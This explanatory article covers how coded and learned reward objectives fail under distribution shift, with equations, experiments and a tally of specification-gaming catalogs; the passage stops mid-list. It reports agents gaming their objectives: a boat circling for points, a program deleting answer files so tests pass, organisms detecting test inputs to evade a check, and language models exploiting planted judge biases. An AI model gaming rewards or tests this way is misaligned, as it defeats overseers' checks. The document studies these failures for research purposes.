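# How coded and learned objectives fail under distribution shift

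## Coded objectives, learned objectives and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Somebody has to supply the scoring procedure, and it can fail in situations nobody prepared it for. Distribution shift means that the situations a system meets no longer resemble those its makers built or trained it for.

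A designer trains a robot arm to lift a red block and set it on a blue one. The arm's policy is the rule or network that picks its movements. The designer wants the red block to rest firmly on the blue one, with nothing knocked over along the way. This is the true objective. Training cannot score it directly, because part of it exists only in the designer's head. Training therefore needs a proxy, a substitute that a computer can evaluate millions of times.

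The proxy can be a short program that reads the coordinates of both blocks and returns 1 if the red block is within a centimeter of the point directly above the blue one, and 0 otherwise. The programmer may add partial credit. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues gave a simulated arm 0.25 once a brick was 3 cm above the table and 1.0 for a finished stack. Any proxy written as a program, formula or logical rule is a coded objective. It is hand-coded if a person wrote it and synthesized if a search procedure or a language model generated it. Either way, what to measure must be chosen first, and the measurements must be available. Popov and colleagues point out that locating the bricks on a physical robot takes extra instruments.

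A neural network that takes in video can do the same job without anyone defining stacking. People repeatedly pick the better of two short clips of the arm, and the network learns to assign scores that agree with their picks. The trained network is a learned reward model, which can also be trained on ratings or labeled outcomes instead of comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, because they saw no clear way to write a reward for that behavior by hand. The training took 900 comparisons, less than an hour of human time. Where single frames carry too little information, the network can take in a whole sequence. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) describes a reward model with a memory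 component that combines successive images before it produces a score.

### From comparisons to a score

A comparison is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the version that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, every item has a hidden positive strength, and a judge picks item A over item B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as an exponential lets the underlying score R be any number, positive or negative:

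$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

For video clips, R(A) is the total reward the network assigns to clip A over its length. The predicted split among judges depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores. If the scores are equal, the predicted split is even, and if one clip scores 2 higher, 88% of judges are predicted to choose it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

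Fitting the network means minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions match the human choices. For one comparison, with w the clip the person chose and l the clip the person rejected, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(w) - R(l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two clips score the same, 0.13 if the chosen clip leads by 2, 0.02 if it leads by 4, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. So the loss is low when the chosen clip is ahead, falls only slightly as a lead widens, and is high when the network scores the rejected clip much higher. Because people also make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the loss, and neither does changing the score of a clip that nobody compared with another, so on clips unlike the labeled ones the score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

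Both kinds of proxy can err in either direction. A false positive rewards bad behavior. For example, the network might return a high score when the arm holds the red block between the camera and the blue one, so that they look stacked on video. A false negative fails to reward good behavior, as when the program returns 0 for a sound stack because the red block is 12 millimeters off center. False negatives slow learning or steer the policy toward another way of doing the job. False positives can lead the policy to learn the bad behavior, but only if it can find them and repeat them often enough for training to reinforce them. A false positive that meets this condition is an exploitable error. If the network gives a high score to a screen of static, an arm that cannot produce static cannot exploit that error.

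### Two sources of shift

The situations a proxy has to score can change because the world changes or because the policy does. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, make the split exact for language models. Their setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. The chance of meeting a given prompt x with a given response y is a product:

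$$D_\theta(x, y) = \rho(x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here ρ is the frequency of each prompt and π is the policy's probability of each response. When users start asking about new subjects, ρ changes, which is an environment shift. When training makes the policy answer differently, π changes, which is an optimization-induced shift.

The robot's environment would shift if, for example, someone replaced the table with one 4 centimeters higher. A program that measures a block's height from the floor might then reward a lift that never happened, even though the policy did nothing to cause the error.

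Christiano and colleagues ran into the other kind of shift in the video game Pong, when they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. In this test, a program that read the game's true reward made the comparisons in place of people. The reward model captured only part of what makes play good. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The policy had changed to a style of play for which the early comparisons gave poor guidance, although the game itself was the same.

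More comparisons of the starting policy's responses would not necessarily have helped. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers the normal case, in which a reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly. Even with unlimited data, the best fit to the starting policy's responses is then generally a worse fit to a later policy's responses. Training against it can produce overoptimization, where the proxy keeps rising while the true objective falls. The paper's remedy is to reweight the old comparisons, giving more influence to responses that the current policy is likely to produce.

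Tang and colleagues also bound the gap between a policy's value under the reward model and its value under the true reward. The gap is at most the reward model's typical error on its training data, multiplied by a coefficient for how far the situations have moved. That coefficient is at most the product of one factor for the shift in prompts and one for the shift in policy. If each factor is 3, the error can grow up to ninefold. The actual gap may be smaller, but the bound explains why a modest shift of each kind may be worse than either alone.

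Developers usually restrain the policy's part of the shift with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's behavior has moved from the starting policy's:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

KL divergence is the average, over samples of what the trained policy does, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each sample is than it was at the start. If the arm at first grips the block from the left and from the right equally often, and after training grips from the left 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. If it always grips from the left, the divergence is 0.69. It would also be 0.69 for an arm that always gripped from the right and dropped the block each time, because KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, regardless of how well it performs. It also doesn't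 measure environment shift, so if the table changes but the policy stays the same, the divergence is zero.

Some learned rewards remain reliable as the policy changes. In an experiment in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model graded a small model's answers over 100 steps of training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the answers' true accuracy throughout, because the grader erred slightly toward false negatives. The small model did not learn to exploit the grader.

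### A correct objective and a wrong goal

An agent can behave badly after a distribution shift even when its coded objective is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game that gives 10 points only for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere for the test, the agent dodged enemies and obstacles as skillfully as before, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent had learned to move right instead of to reach the coin.

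*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a system in a new setting can still do the intended task, but its behavior fits some other goal. The definition excludes cases where the system can no longer do the task. One of the paper's examples is an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner competently and collected negative reward, scoring lower than if it had stood still.

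Scoring the bad behavior with the objective itself shows whether the objective is wrong or the policy learned the wrong goal. The CoinRun reward function gives no reward to an agent that runs past the coin, so the fault lies in what the policy learned. If a reward program rewards an agent for a block it never lifted, the program is at fault. These faults need different repairs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models the danger as an increase in the share of levels where the intended goal and the wrong one require different behavior, from nearly none in training to nearly all in deployment. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior without any change to the reward.

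An agent can also cause the shift that exposes its wrong goal. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees in a small world where trees grow back more slowly when fewer are left. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees, then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur in one system, when its designers specify the goal imperfectly and what it learns from that specification also generalizes badly.

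### What "abrupt" can mean

The literature does not fully support the common view that coded objectives work up to some point and then fail abruptly and completely, while learned objectives drift gradually as the policy exploits them. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the gap between proxy and true reward as often appearing in a sharp transition, citing a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues. According to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), the agents in that study were exploiting a learned reward.

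Part of the confusion comes from the word "abrupt", which can mean a jump in the score between similar situations, a jump in behavior during training, or a jump in behavior as agents become more capable. Evidence that one of these happens doesn't establish whether the others do.

The question about scores concerns only the proxy, before anyone trains on it. Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking reward gave a brick no credit for height at 2.9 centimeters and 0.25 at 3.1 centimeters. But a fuller version of the reward included terms that vary smoothly with distance, so a coded objective need not have steps. A neural network's output is usually continuous in its input, so it can't have a literal step, but it can still have a very steep slope.

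To detect jumps during training, researchers track how often a policy uses an exploit. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming problems in environments with known loopholes. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which half of the sampled answers exploit a loophole. Some policies that rarely did so at first discovered the exploit and rapidly came to use it more. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge and planted a bias in it, a bonus for some irrelevant feature such as self-praise. They describe the exploitation as gradual, yet in all but one of the runs that went wrong, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. This is evidence against the idea that policies exploit learned judges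 only gradually, although the planted bonus was all or nothing, which gave this judge a sharp threshold much like a program's. Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478, so 100 steps, the period over which the reward in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* held up, is a rather short test.

Slow climbs and sudden jumps both cross the halfway mark, so an onset date alone doesn't show how fast a failure developed. To measure speed, Wang and colleagues dated each onset using twelve different thresholds. On one dataset, the dates for self-praise fell within 14 steps of each other, while those for a bonus on a particular output format were spread over 142 steps. By this measure, the same judge produced a quick failure with one planted bias and a slow failure with the other.

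Capability is another separate issue because it involves comparing different agents. Pan and colleagues trained policies of increasing size on nine hand-coded proxies. The true reward fell for five of them, and for four of those it fell suddenly once the agent passed some threshold. One proxy rewarded high average speed on a highway where the designer wanted short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge a car into traffic, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, where it didn't slow other cars. Average speed is a smooth quantity, so behavior can change suddenly without a sudden change in the score. Because none of the proxies was learned, the experiment doesn't show whether learned ones would do better.

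How suddenly a failure comes also doesn't determine how much harm it does. When the sound stack is 12 millimeters off center, the score drops abruptly from 1 to 0, but nobody is hurt. In training, a failure is catastrophic when the true objective ends up below what the starting policy achieved, whether it falls quickly or slowly. Wang and colleagues started from a model that scored 31.7 on a test of instruction following. The run with the format bonus, where the shortcut spread slowest, and a run with a bonus for certain words, where it spread fast, both ended at 27.3. On health questions, a run with a similar word bonus also went wrong quickly but finished at 44.4, above the starting model's 42.8 and below the 47.4 that training reached with no planted bias.

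## How a coded objective scores situations its author did not foresee

A reward program runs the same calculation in every situation, including those its author never thought about. Unless the author wrote a special case for unfamiliar situations, the program returns a number that looks like any other, even though it may be wrong.

### From sensor to score

Cameras and joint sensors supply raw readings, and software turns these into variables, such as a block's height or the distance between two blocks. The program then applies predicates, which are tests that come out true or false, such as whether the red block is at least 3 cm above the table. Finally, it weights the results and adds them up:

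$$R(s) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i\big(x(s)\big)$$

Here s is the situation and x(s) is the set of variables the software extracts from it. Each f is one term, either a predicate (1 if true, 0 if false) or a smooth quantity such as a distance, and w is its weight.

A coded objective can give the wrong score when a sensor reading is wrong, even if every later calculation is correct. If glare on the camera makes the software place a resting block 8 cm above the table, the program gives the bonus for lifting. A small error affects the bonus only when the block's height is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 3 cm, an error of 2 mm makes no difference for a block at 1 cm or 10 cm, but it can determine whether a block at 2.9 cm earns the bonus.

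Omitted variables cause a different kind of error. If x(s) contains only the positions of the two blocks, then two situations with the same block positions get the same score whatever the weights are, even if the arm has knocked a glass off the table in one of them.

Categories can also be missing. If the vision software labels everything it detects as red block, blue block or table, it will probably label a red mug "red block", and the program will then reward the arm for stacking the mug. The weights can be wrong too. Pan and colleagues call this misweighting and distinguish it from measuring the wrong quantity or measuring over too small an area.

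### The flipped brick

Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking reward shows how a reasonable test can come out true for the wrong reason. They state the assumption behind their 3 cm rule, that a brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it. While designing the reward, they found that the arm sometimes flipped the brick over instead, because the program measured height from the wrong reference point on the brick.

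Krakovna's *Specification gaming* identifies that point as the brick's bottom face. If the brick is 3.5 cm tall, its bottom face is at a height of zero when the brick is upright on the table and 3.5 cm when it is upside down. When the brick is upside down, the predicate is true and the arm receives the grasping bonus even though it is holding nothing.

DeepMind (2020), the version of this post on the company's site, describes the arm as rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face. That wording led one reader to ask why the arm didn't set the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the face further. Krakovna replied that the bonus was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm, so extra height earned nothing and flipping the brick was the easier way to get it.

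Stacking the bricks would have scored higher than the flip under the reward that Popov and colleagues published. Episodes lasted 150 steps, and the arm received its reward at every step. An arm that flipped the brick by step 20 and then did nothing would collect 0.25 on each of the remaining 130 steps, or 32.5 in total. An arm that finished a stack by step 50 would collect about 100 from the stack alone. But random movements very rarely produce a stack and easily tip a brick over, so a learning agent is likely to find the smaller reward first.

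Two other failures from the same project occurred even though the measurements were correct. In one, the reward terms for reaching and grasping led the arm to grip the brick in a way that made it unsuitable for stacking. In the other, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

There is a standard way to keep intermediate rewards from changing which behavior is best. The designer gives every situation a potential Φ, a number for how close it is to the goal, and rewards each step by the change in potential:

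$$r_{\text{extra}} = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the situation after the step, and γ is a discount factor at or just below 1. An arm that raises the brick's bottom face past 3 cm now gets the bonus once, gets nothing for keeping it there, and loses the bonus if the face drops back below that height. Over a whole route the gains and losses cancel, so the best policies stay the same even if Φ refers to the wrong face of the brick. A poor choice of Φ can still slow learning, and the reward for the finished stack has to be right.

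### A formula that works at any height

Some coded objectives handle unfamiliar situations perfectly well. Take a rule for lifting that returns minus the distance, in centimeters, between the block's height h and a target height of 5 cm:

$$R = -\lvert h - 5 \rvert$$

The score is −2.1 at a height of 2.9 cm, −1.9 at 3.1 cm, 0 at the target and −35 at 40 cm. We can tell that the score at 40 cm is right without testing a block at that height. The rule also has no jumps, so a small error in the measured height causes an equally small error in the score.

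The rule ignores orientation, however, so a block held upside down at 5 cm gets a perfect score. If the program measures h at the bottom face, flipping a 3.5 cm brick on the table improves the score from −5 to −1.5. A proper lift earns more, so the arm can still gain by lifting, whereas the fixed bonus was the same for a flip as for a lift. Like the threshold, the smooth formula omits orientation. It extrapolates correctly to new heights, but its score does not reflect any other variable.

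### Rewards for sequences of events

Many tasks depend on the order of events, which a formula about the present moment cannot express. A reward machine tracks this order using a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with the event that triggers it and the reward for following it. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an agent on a grid that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Reaching a coffee machine moves the reward machine from its start state to a second state, and reaching the office from that second state gives a reward of 1. An agent that reaches the office without coffee gets nothing. The reward machine's state serves as a memory of whether the agent has fetched coffee, which the agent's position alone does not show.

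The diagram refers only to events such as "coffee" and "office", and a separate piece of software, the labelling function, determines when they have happened. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car at an intersection. Engineers can write the rules for its behavior precisely, but the car has to detect whether a pedestrian is crossing using cameras and laser sensors that may be wrong or obstructed.

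Signal temporal logic is another formal language for requirements that extend over time. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary tests on measurements, and it can return a degree of success, called robustness, in place of true or false. The robustness of "h is above 3" is h − 3. For two requirements joined by "and", the robustness is the smaller of the two values. For "eventually", it is the largest value over the period, and for "always" the smallest. Take the requirement that at some moment the red block is more than 3 cm up and less than 1 cm from the point directly above the blue one. With d for that distance, its robustness is

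$$\rho = \max_t\, \min\big(h_t - 3,\; 1 - d_t\big)$$

A sound stack that is 12 millimeters off center, with the red block 3.5 cm up, has a robustness of −0.2 because it misses the requirement by 2 millimeters. An all-or-nothing score would be 0, however small the miss. If the block is 9 millimeters off center, the robustness is 0.1, so measurement errors of less than a millimeter cannot turn the success into a failure. Even a logical rule can therefore give a continuous score. The author still has to put the measurements on a common scale, because taking the smaller of a distance and an angle is meaningless until someone decides how many degrees count as much as a centimeter.

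### What noise does to reward machines

A sensor that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it reports a rare event. Parac and colleagues' grid has 108 cells, two of which hold coffee machines. If the sensor checks every cell once, it will on average signal coffee correctly 1.98 times and falsely 1.06 times. When it signals coffee, the chance that it is right is only 65%.

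A program can handle such probabilities by applying a threshold, but its performance can depend heavily on the threshold chosen. Parac and colleagues tested this with agents that had to learn the reward machine from experience, using sensors whose signals were 80% reliable. The agents did well with a threshold of 0.7, but at 0.9 the software rejected every event and they could not learn a machine at all. This fits the common view that coded objectives fail abruptly and completely, but the cause was one badly chosen constant.

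The alternative is to keep a probability for each state of the machine and update it with every reading. This removes the threshold, but it treats repeated readings from one place as independent when they are not. In Parac and colleagues' example, the agent stays in the cell where the sensor fired. The software counts each repeated signal as new evidence, so the probability it assigns to the agent having its coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%, although nothing new has happened.

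Li and colleagues observed how agents act on such beliefs. In one task, a mining robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. If the robot estimates a 30% chance that a cell holds gold, digging there repeatedly should leave the probability that it has dug up gold at 30%. The software counts each dig as an independent 30% chance, so the probability rises to 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. Agents trained with this method dug in the same cell again and again. In a simulated kitchen, agents often stayed in the foyer while the software's estimated probability that the chores inside were done kept rising.

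Li and colleagues used the true rewards in training, so these agents never received a reward for a false belief, but they had bad information about how much of the task they had completed. If the program had computed the reward from the same belief, the agents could have exploited the error by digging repeatedly. A method that estimated the machine's state from the whole history performed almost as well as an agent with perfect labels, but in the three larger environments it needed a neural network trained on 2,000 episodes with correct labels.

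Labels can also become noisy after training. In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) trained agents with correct, hand-written reward machines and perfect labels until the agents succeeded every time, then altered a random share of the labels by removing an event or replacing it with another. In CookieWorld, an agent presses a button and looks for the cookie that appears in one of two rooms. In SymbolWorld, it sees a symbol at the start and must fetch the matching one.

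| Share of labels altered | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

The success rate falls steadily in both columns as the noise increases, though much faster in one game than in the other. A single episode, however, can fail completely because of one wrong label. Nodari and Cerutti found that every failure in SymbolWorld ended with the agent at the wrong symbol. If the noise alters the label when the agent first sees its instruction, the machine moves to the state for another symbol. The agent then fetches that symbol competently, even if every later label is correct.

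When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors in the coffee task noisy, agents with the correct, hand-written reward machine did worse than agents with a synthesized one. Under the hand-written machine, every step carried a small chance of a false "coffee" together with a false "office", which would complete the task. These chances added up over an episode, so it could end early. They added up more slowly under the synthesized machine.

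### Treating the written reward as evidence

Better handling of noise doesn't help with things the author left out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The test case is Lavaland, a grid on which a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then has to cross maps where 5% of the cells are lava, which the designer never considered.

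The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the environment they tested:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\,\big]\Big)$$

The written weights are w̃, and the weights the designer really wants are w*. The vector φ(ξ) adds up the features of the route ξ that a robot takes on the test map when it follows the written weights, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible set of true weights, given the written ones. Changing the weight on grass would have changed the robot's route on the designer's maps, so the written weight is evidence of what the designer wants. No route on those maps crossed lava, so every possible weight on lava fits the designer's choice equally well, and the written reward doesn't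 change the robot's uncertainty about lava.

The robot then samples plausible weights and picks the route with the highest worst-case score. Suppose the written reward gives lava a weight of 0. Under that reward, the straight route, which crosses one lava cell, scores 8, and a detour that avoids lava scores 6. If the true weight could be anything from −10 to 10, the straight route could score as low as −2, while the detour scores 6 whatever the weight, so the robot takes the detour.

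Robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed. Lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the robot went to a target on which both agreed. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 numbers for each cell, none of which directly indicated the terrain type. The method still worked well when the reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as a target.

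The robot is cautious about anything unfamiliar, so it can miss rewards. If the unknown terrain were a pot of gold worth 10, the straight route would be worth 18, and the robot would still take the detour. Worst-case planning also depends on where the designer puts the zero point of the features. An option with a value of zero on every feature scores 0 under all weights, so the robot picks it unless the alternative is better under every sampled weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the average features of the training map. They suspect this worked because the training and test maps were so similar.

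Their method also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the features, or close to one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this condition by letting the true reward come from any family of functions for which the robot can approximate the Bayesian calculation, though the written reward is still a weighted sum. Neither version would catch the flipped brick if the only feature were the height of the bottom face. The robot can be uncertain about lava because lava changes something it measures, but without a feature for orientation, it could not be uncertain about whether orientation matters.

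### Reading, testing and patching the code

People can inspect a reward program line by line. Once Popov and colleagues had seen the arm flip the brick, they could trace the behavior to one wrong reference point. Krakovna writes that a fuller specification would require the top face of the red brick to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. A programmer can add both conditions in a few lines, and they then apply at every height and position without new data. The programmer can also automate tests, such as setting the brick upside down in the simulator and checking that the bonus is gone.

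It is much harder to know which tests to run. A computer can quickly try all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions, but those tests leave out any condition that nobody thought of. Krakovna expects the problem to grow as tasks become more complex, because the assumptions that fail are often details that never occurred to the designer. This limits the advantage of readable code. Someone who shared the assumption behind the 3 cm rule would not have foreseen the flip by reading the rule, and the mistake came to light only through a trained agent's behavior.

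Designers can also write less reward code. Popov and colleagues dropped all the intermediate rewards and gave the arm a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise. The arm learned nothing when it began from the usual starting position. They then started each episode at a random point in a successful attempt by a trained controller, sometimes with the brick in the gripper and the stack almost done. The arm then learned the whole task in about a million steps, and there was no grasping bonus to exploit. This approach needs a person or a trained policy that can already do the task, and the program still has to recognize a finished stack.

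## What catalogs and controlled experiments show about hand-coded rewards

The flipped brick is one of dozens of cases on a public list that Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps with colleagues. The list began in April 2018 with 30 entries taken from older collections, and anyone can propose new ones through an online form. By April 2020 it had around 60. A later copy, misleadingly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69, the newest from 2023. The list covers what Krakovna calls specification gaming, which is behavior that satisfies the objective as written without achieving what the designer intended. The behavior also has to be a clear hack rather than just a poor solution.

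*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar stories from a field that breeds designs by computer. The computer copies candidate designs with random changes and keeps those that score best on a fitness function, which is usually a coded objective. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, with the researchers involved as co-authors. Some of the 32 describe successes beyond what anyone expected.

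*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel co-written by Krakovna and Lehman, presents 26 cases from across machine learning, 16 of them previously undocumented. It mostly leaves out staged tests of whether an AI system will misbehave.

### A boat, a jumper, a landing and a deleted file

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a video game in which players try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went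 the wrong way along the track, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

Suppose the boat scores 400 points for a full race, which then ends, or 6 points a second for circling. Circling is ahead after 67 seconds, and its lead keeps growing. If the game stopped after a minute, finishing the race would score more. The fault depends on the length of the game and the reappearing targets as well as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that the boat would probably not have learned to circle forever with a different layout of targets or without the lagoon. A reward based on changes in a potential set by position on the course would have given the boat no net reward for a lap of the lagoon.

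The same thing happened in a set of StarCraft II battles that researchers use to test teams of agents. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields, but some units' shields recover over time. The agents learned to spare those units, wait for the shields to recover and attack again. After the designers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

Repairs to a coded objective can also fail in new ways. Lehman and colleagues recount how Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring each by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower earned nothing for its height. Evolution then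 produced long thin poles with a few large blocks on top. These creatures kicked their foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot high into the air. Some scored nearly ten times better than the earlier jumpers.

In other cases the formula was reasonable but the measurements were wrong. In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop a plane on an aircraft carrier. The score favored low forces on the plane, its cable and its pilot. Almost at once, evolution produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The controllers applied so much force that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

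GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, it scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates had perfect scores but were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the test code gave full marks when the files were missing, so the other candidates' scores suddenly jumped too, regardless of what their own code did.

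### Sorting 62 entries

An earlier copy of Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. They divide as follows, with each entry counted once under its main cause:

| Main cause | Coded objective | Learned objective | No stated objective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The objective omitted something that mattered | 25 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Bug or quirk in a simulator, game, hardware or training code | 18 | 1 | 2 | 21 |
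| Trick on a sensor, test or human rater | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Error in a learned model | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 52 | 7 | 3 | 62 |

The boat and the flipped brick belong in the top row, and the overflowing brake force belongs in the row for bugs. The tricks include the simulated hand that misled human raters and a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner penalized it for hitting its bumper sensors. The vacuum cleaner learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.

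The row for errors in learned models includes a robot arm whose reward came from an image classifier, a network trained to tell pictures of the finished task from other pictures. The arm was supposed to push an object onto a marker, but it found an odd pose that the classifier rated as certain success even though the object was still in the wrong place. The two coded objectives in that row were scores computed inside a learned simulation of the world, and the agents exploited its errors.

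Some entries fit more than one row. In one, an agent used a bug to trick a wall sensor, which is classed here as a trick. The bug in the learned column was a coding mistake that reversed the sign of a learned reward, which taught a language model to write obscene text. Moving a few such entries to other rows would not change the most obvious result, that coded objectives outnumber learned ones by about seven to one.

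No entry reports an injury or a financial loss. Two entries affected people outside the experiment, both in games. A program called Eurisko won a fleet-design tournament two years in a row by exploiting the rules, for example by buying a huge number of stationary, defenseless ships. In the online game Elite Dangerous, a network fault let computer-controlled opponents build overpowered weapons and attack players with them. The other 60 cases stayed within simulators, laboratories and hobby projects.

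### What the counts leave out

This table counts failures but not how many rewards of each kind people tried, so it can't show whether coded objectives fail more often than learned ones. If researchers had trained agents on 5,000 coded objectives and 200 learned ones, the 52 coded failures would be a rate of about 1% and the 7 learned failures a rate of 3.5%.

Of the 62 entries, 28 are from before 2017, and all of those with a stated objective used a coded one. The seven entries with learned objectives date from 2017 to 2019 and make up 11% of the whole list but 21% of the entries from 2017 or later. The copy with 69 entries omits two of the 62 and adds nine, six of which involve language models.

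The collections are also not independent, since 14 of the 62 entries come from Lehman and colleagues. Both favor striking stories. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection and note that researchers usually treat such results as a nuisance, fix the bug and move on. Krakovna excludes merely poor solutions, such as those from a reward that makes an agent slightly worse month after month. This rule makes failures look dramatic in her list, whether or not most failures are.

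Few entries describe how an exploit developed during training, so the list isn't enough to determine whether coded objectives fail abruptly. The fuller accounts in Lehman and colleagues are mixed. The deleted files caused a sudden jump, but Ofria saw an exploit return in a weaker form after a repair. He was trying to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so his system tested each mutant separately and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then rose, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test's unchanging inputs and stop replicating when they saw them. After Ofria made the inputs random, the organisms sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication and sometimes didn't. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and replication rates kept rising.

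A catalog also doesn't show how often a flawed objective does no harm, because people don't report cases where the objective was slightly wrong and the agent performed well anyway. They report failures like the one Dharna and colleagues describe from the 2021 NetHack Challenge. Wins were easy to detect but too rare to learn from, so researchers commonly train agents on the game score instead. Many high-scoring entrants stayed in the early levels killing monsters rather than progressing through the dungeon.

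### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting results for all nine of their flawed proxies, including the harmless ones. They used the Atari game Riverraid and simulators of road traffic, a COVID epidemic in a city modeled on Austin, Texas, and blood sugar in a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each proxy, they also wrote down a true reward, which they used only to evaluate the agents, not to train them.

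They sorted the flaws into three types:

- **Misweighting:** the weights are wrong, as in a traffic reward that counts both commute time and acceleration but penalizes acceleration too little.
- **Wrong ontology:** the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time.
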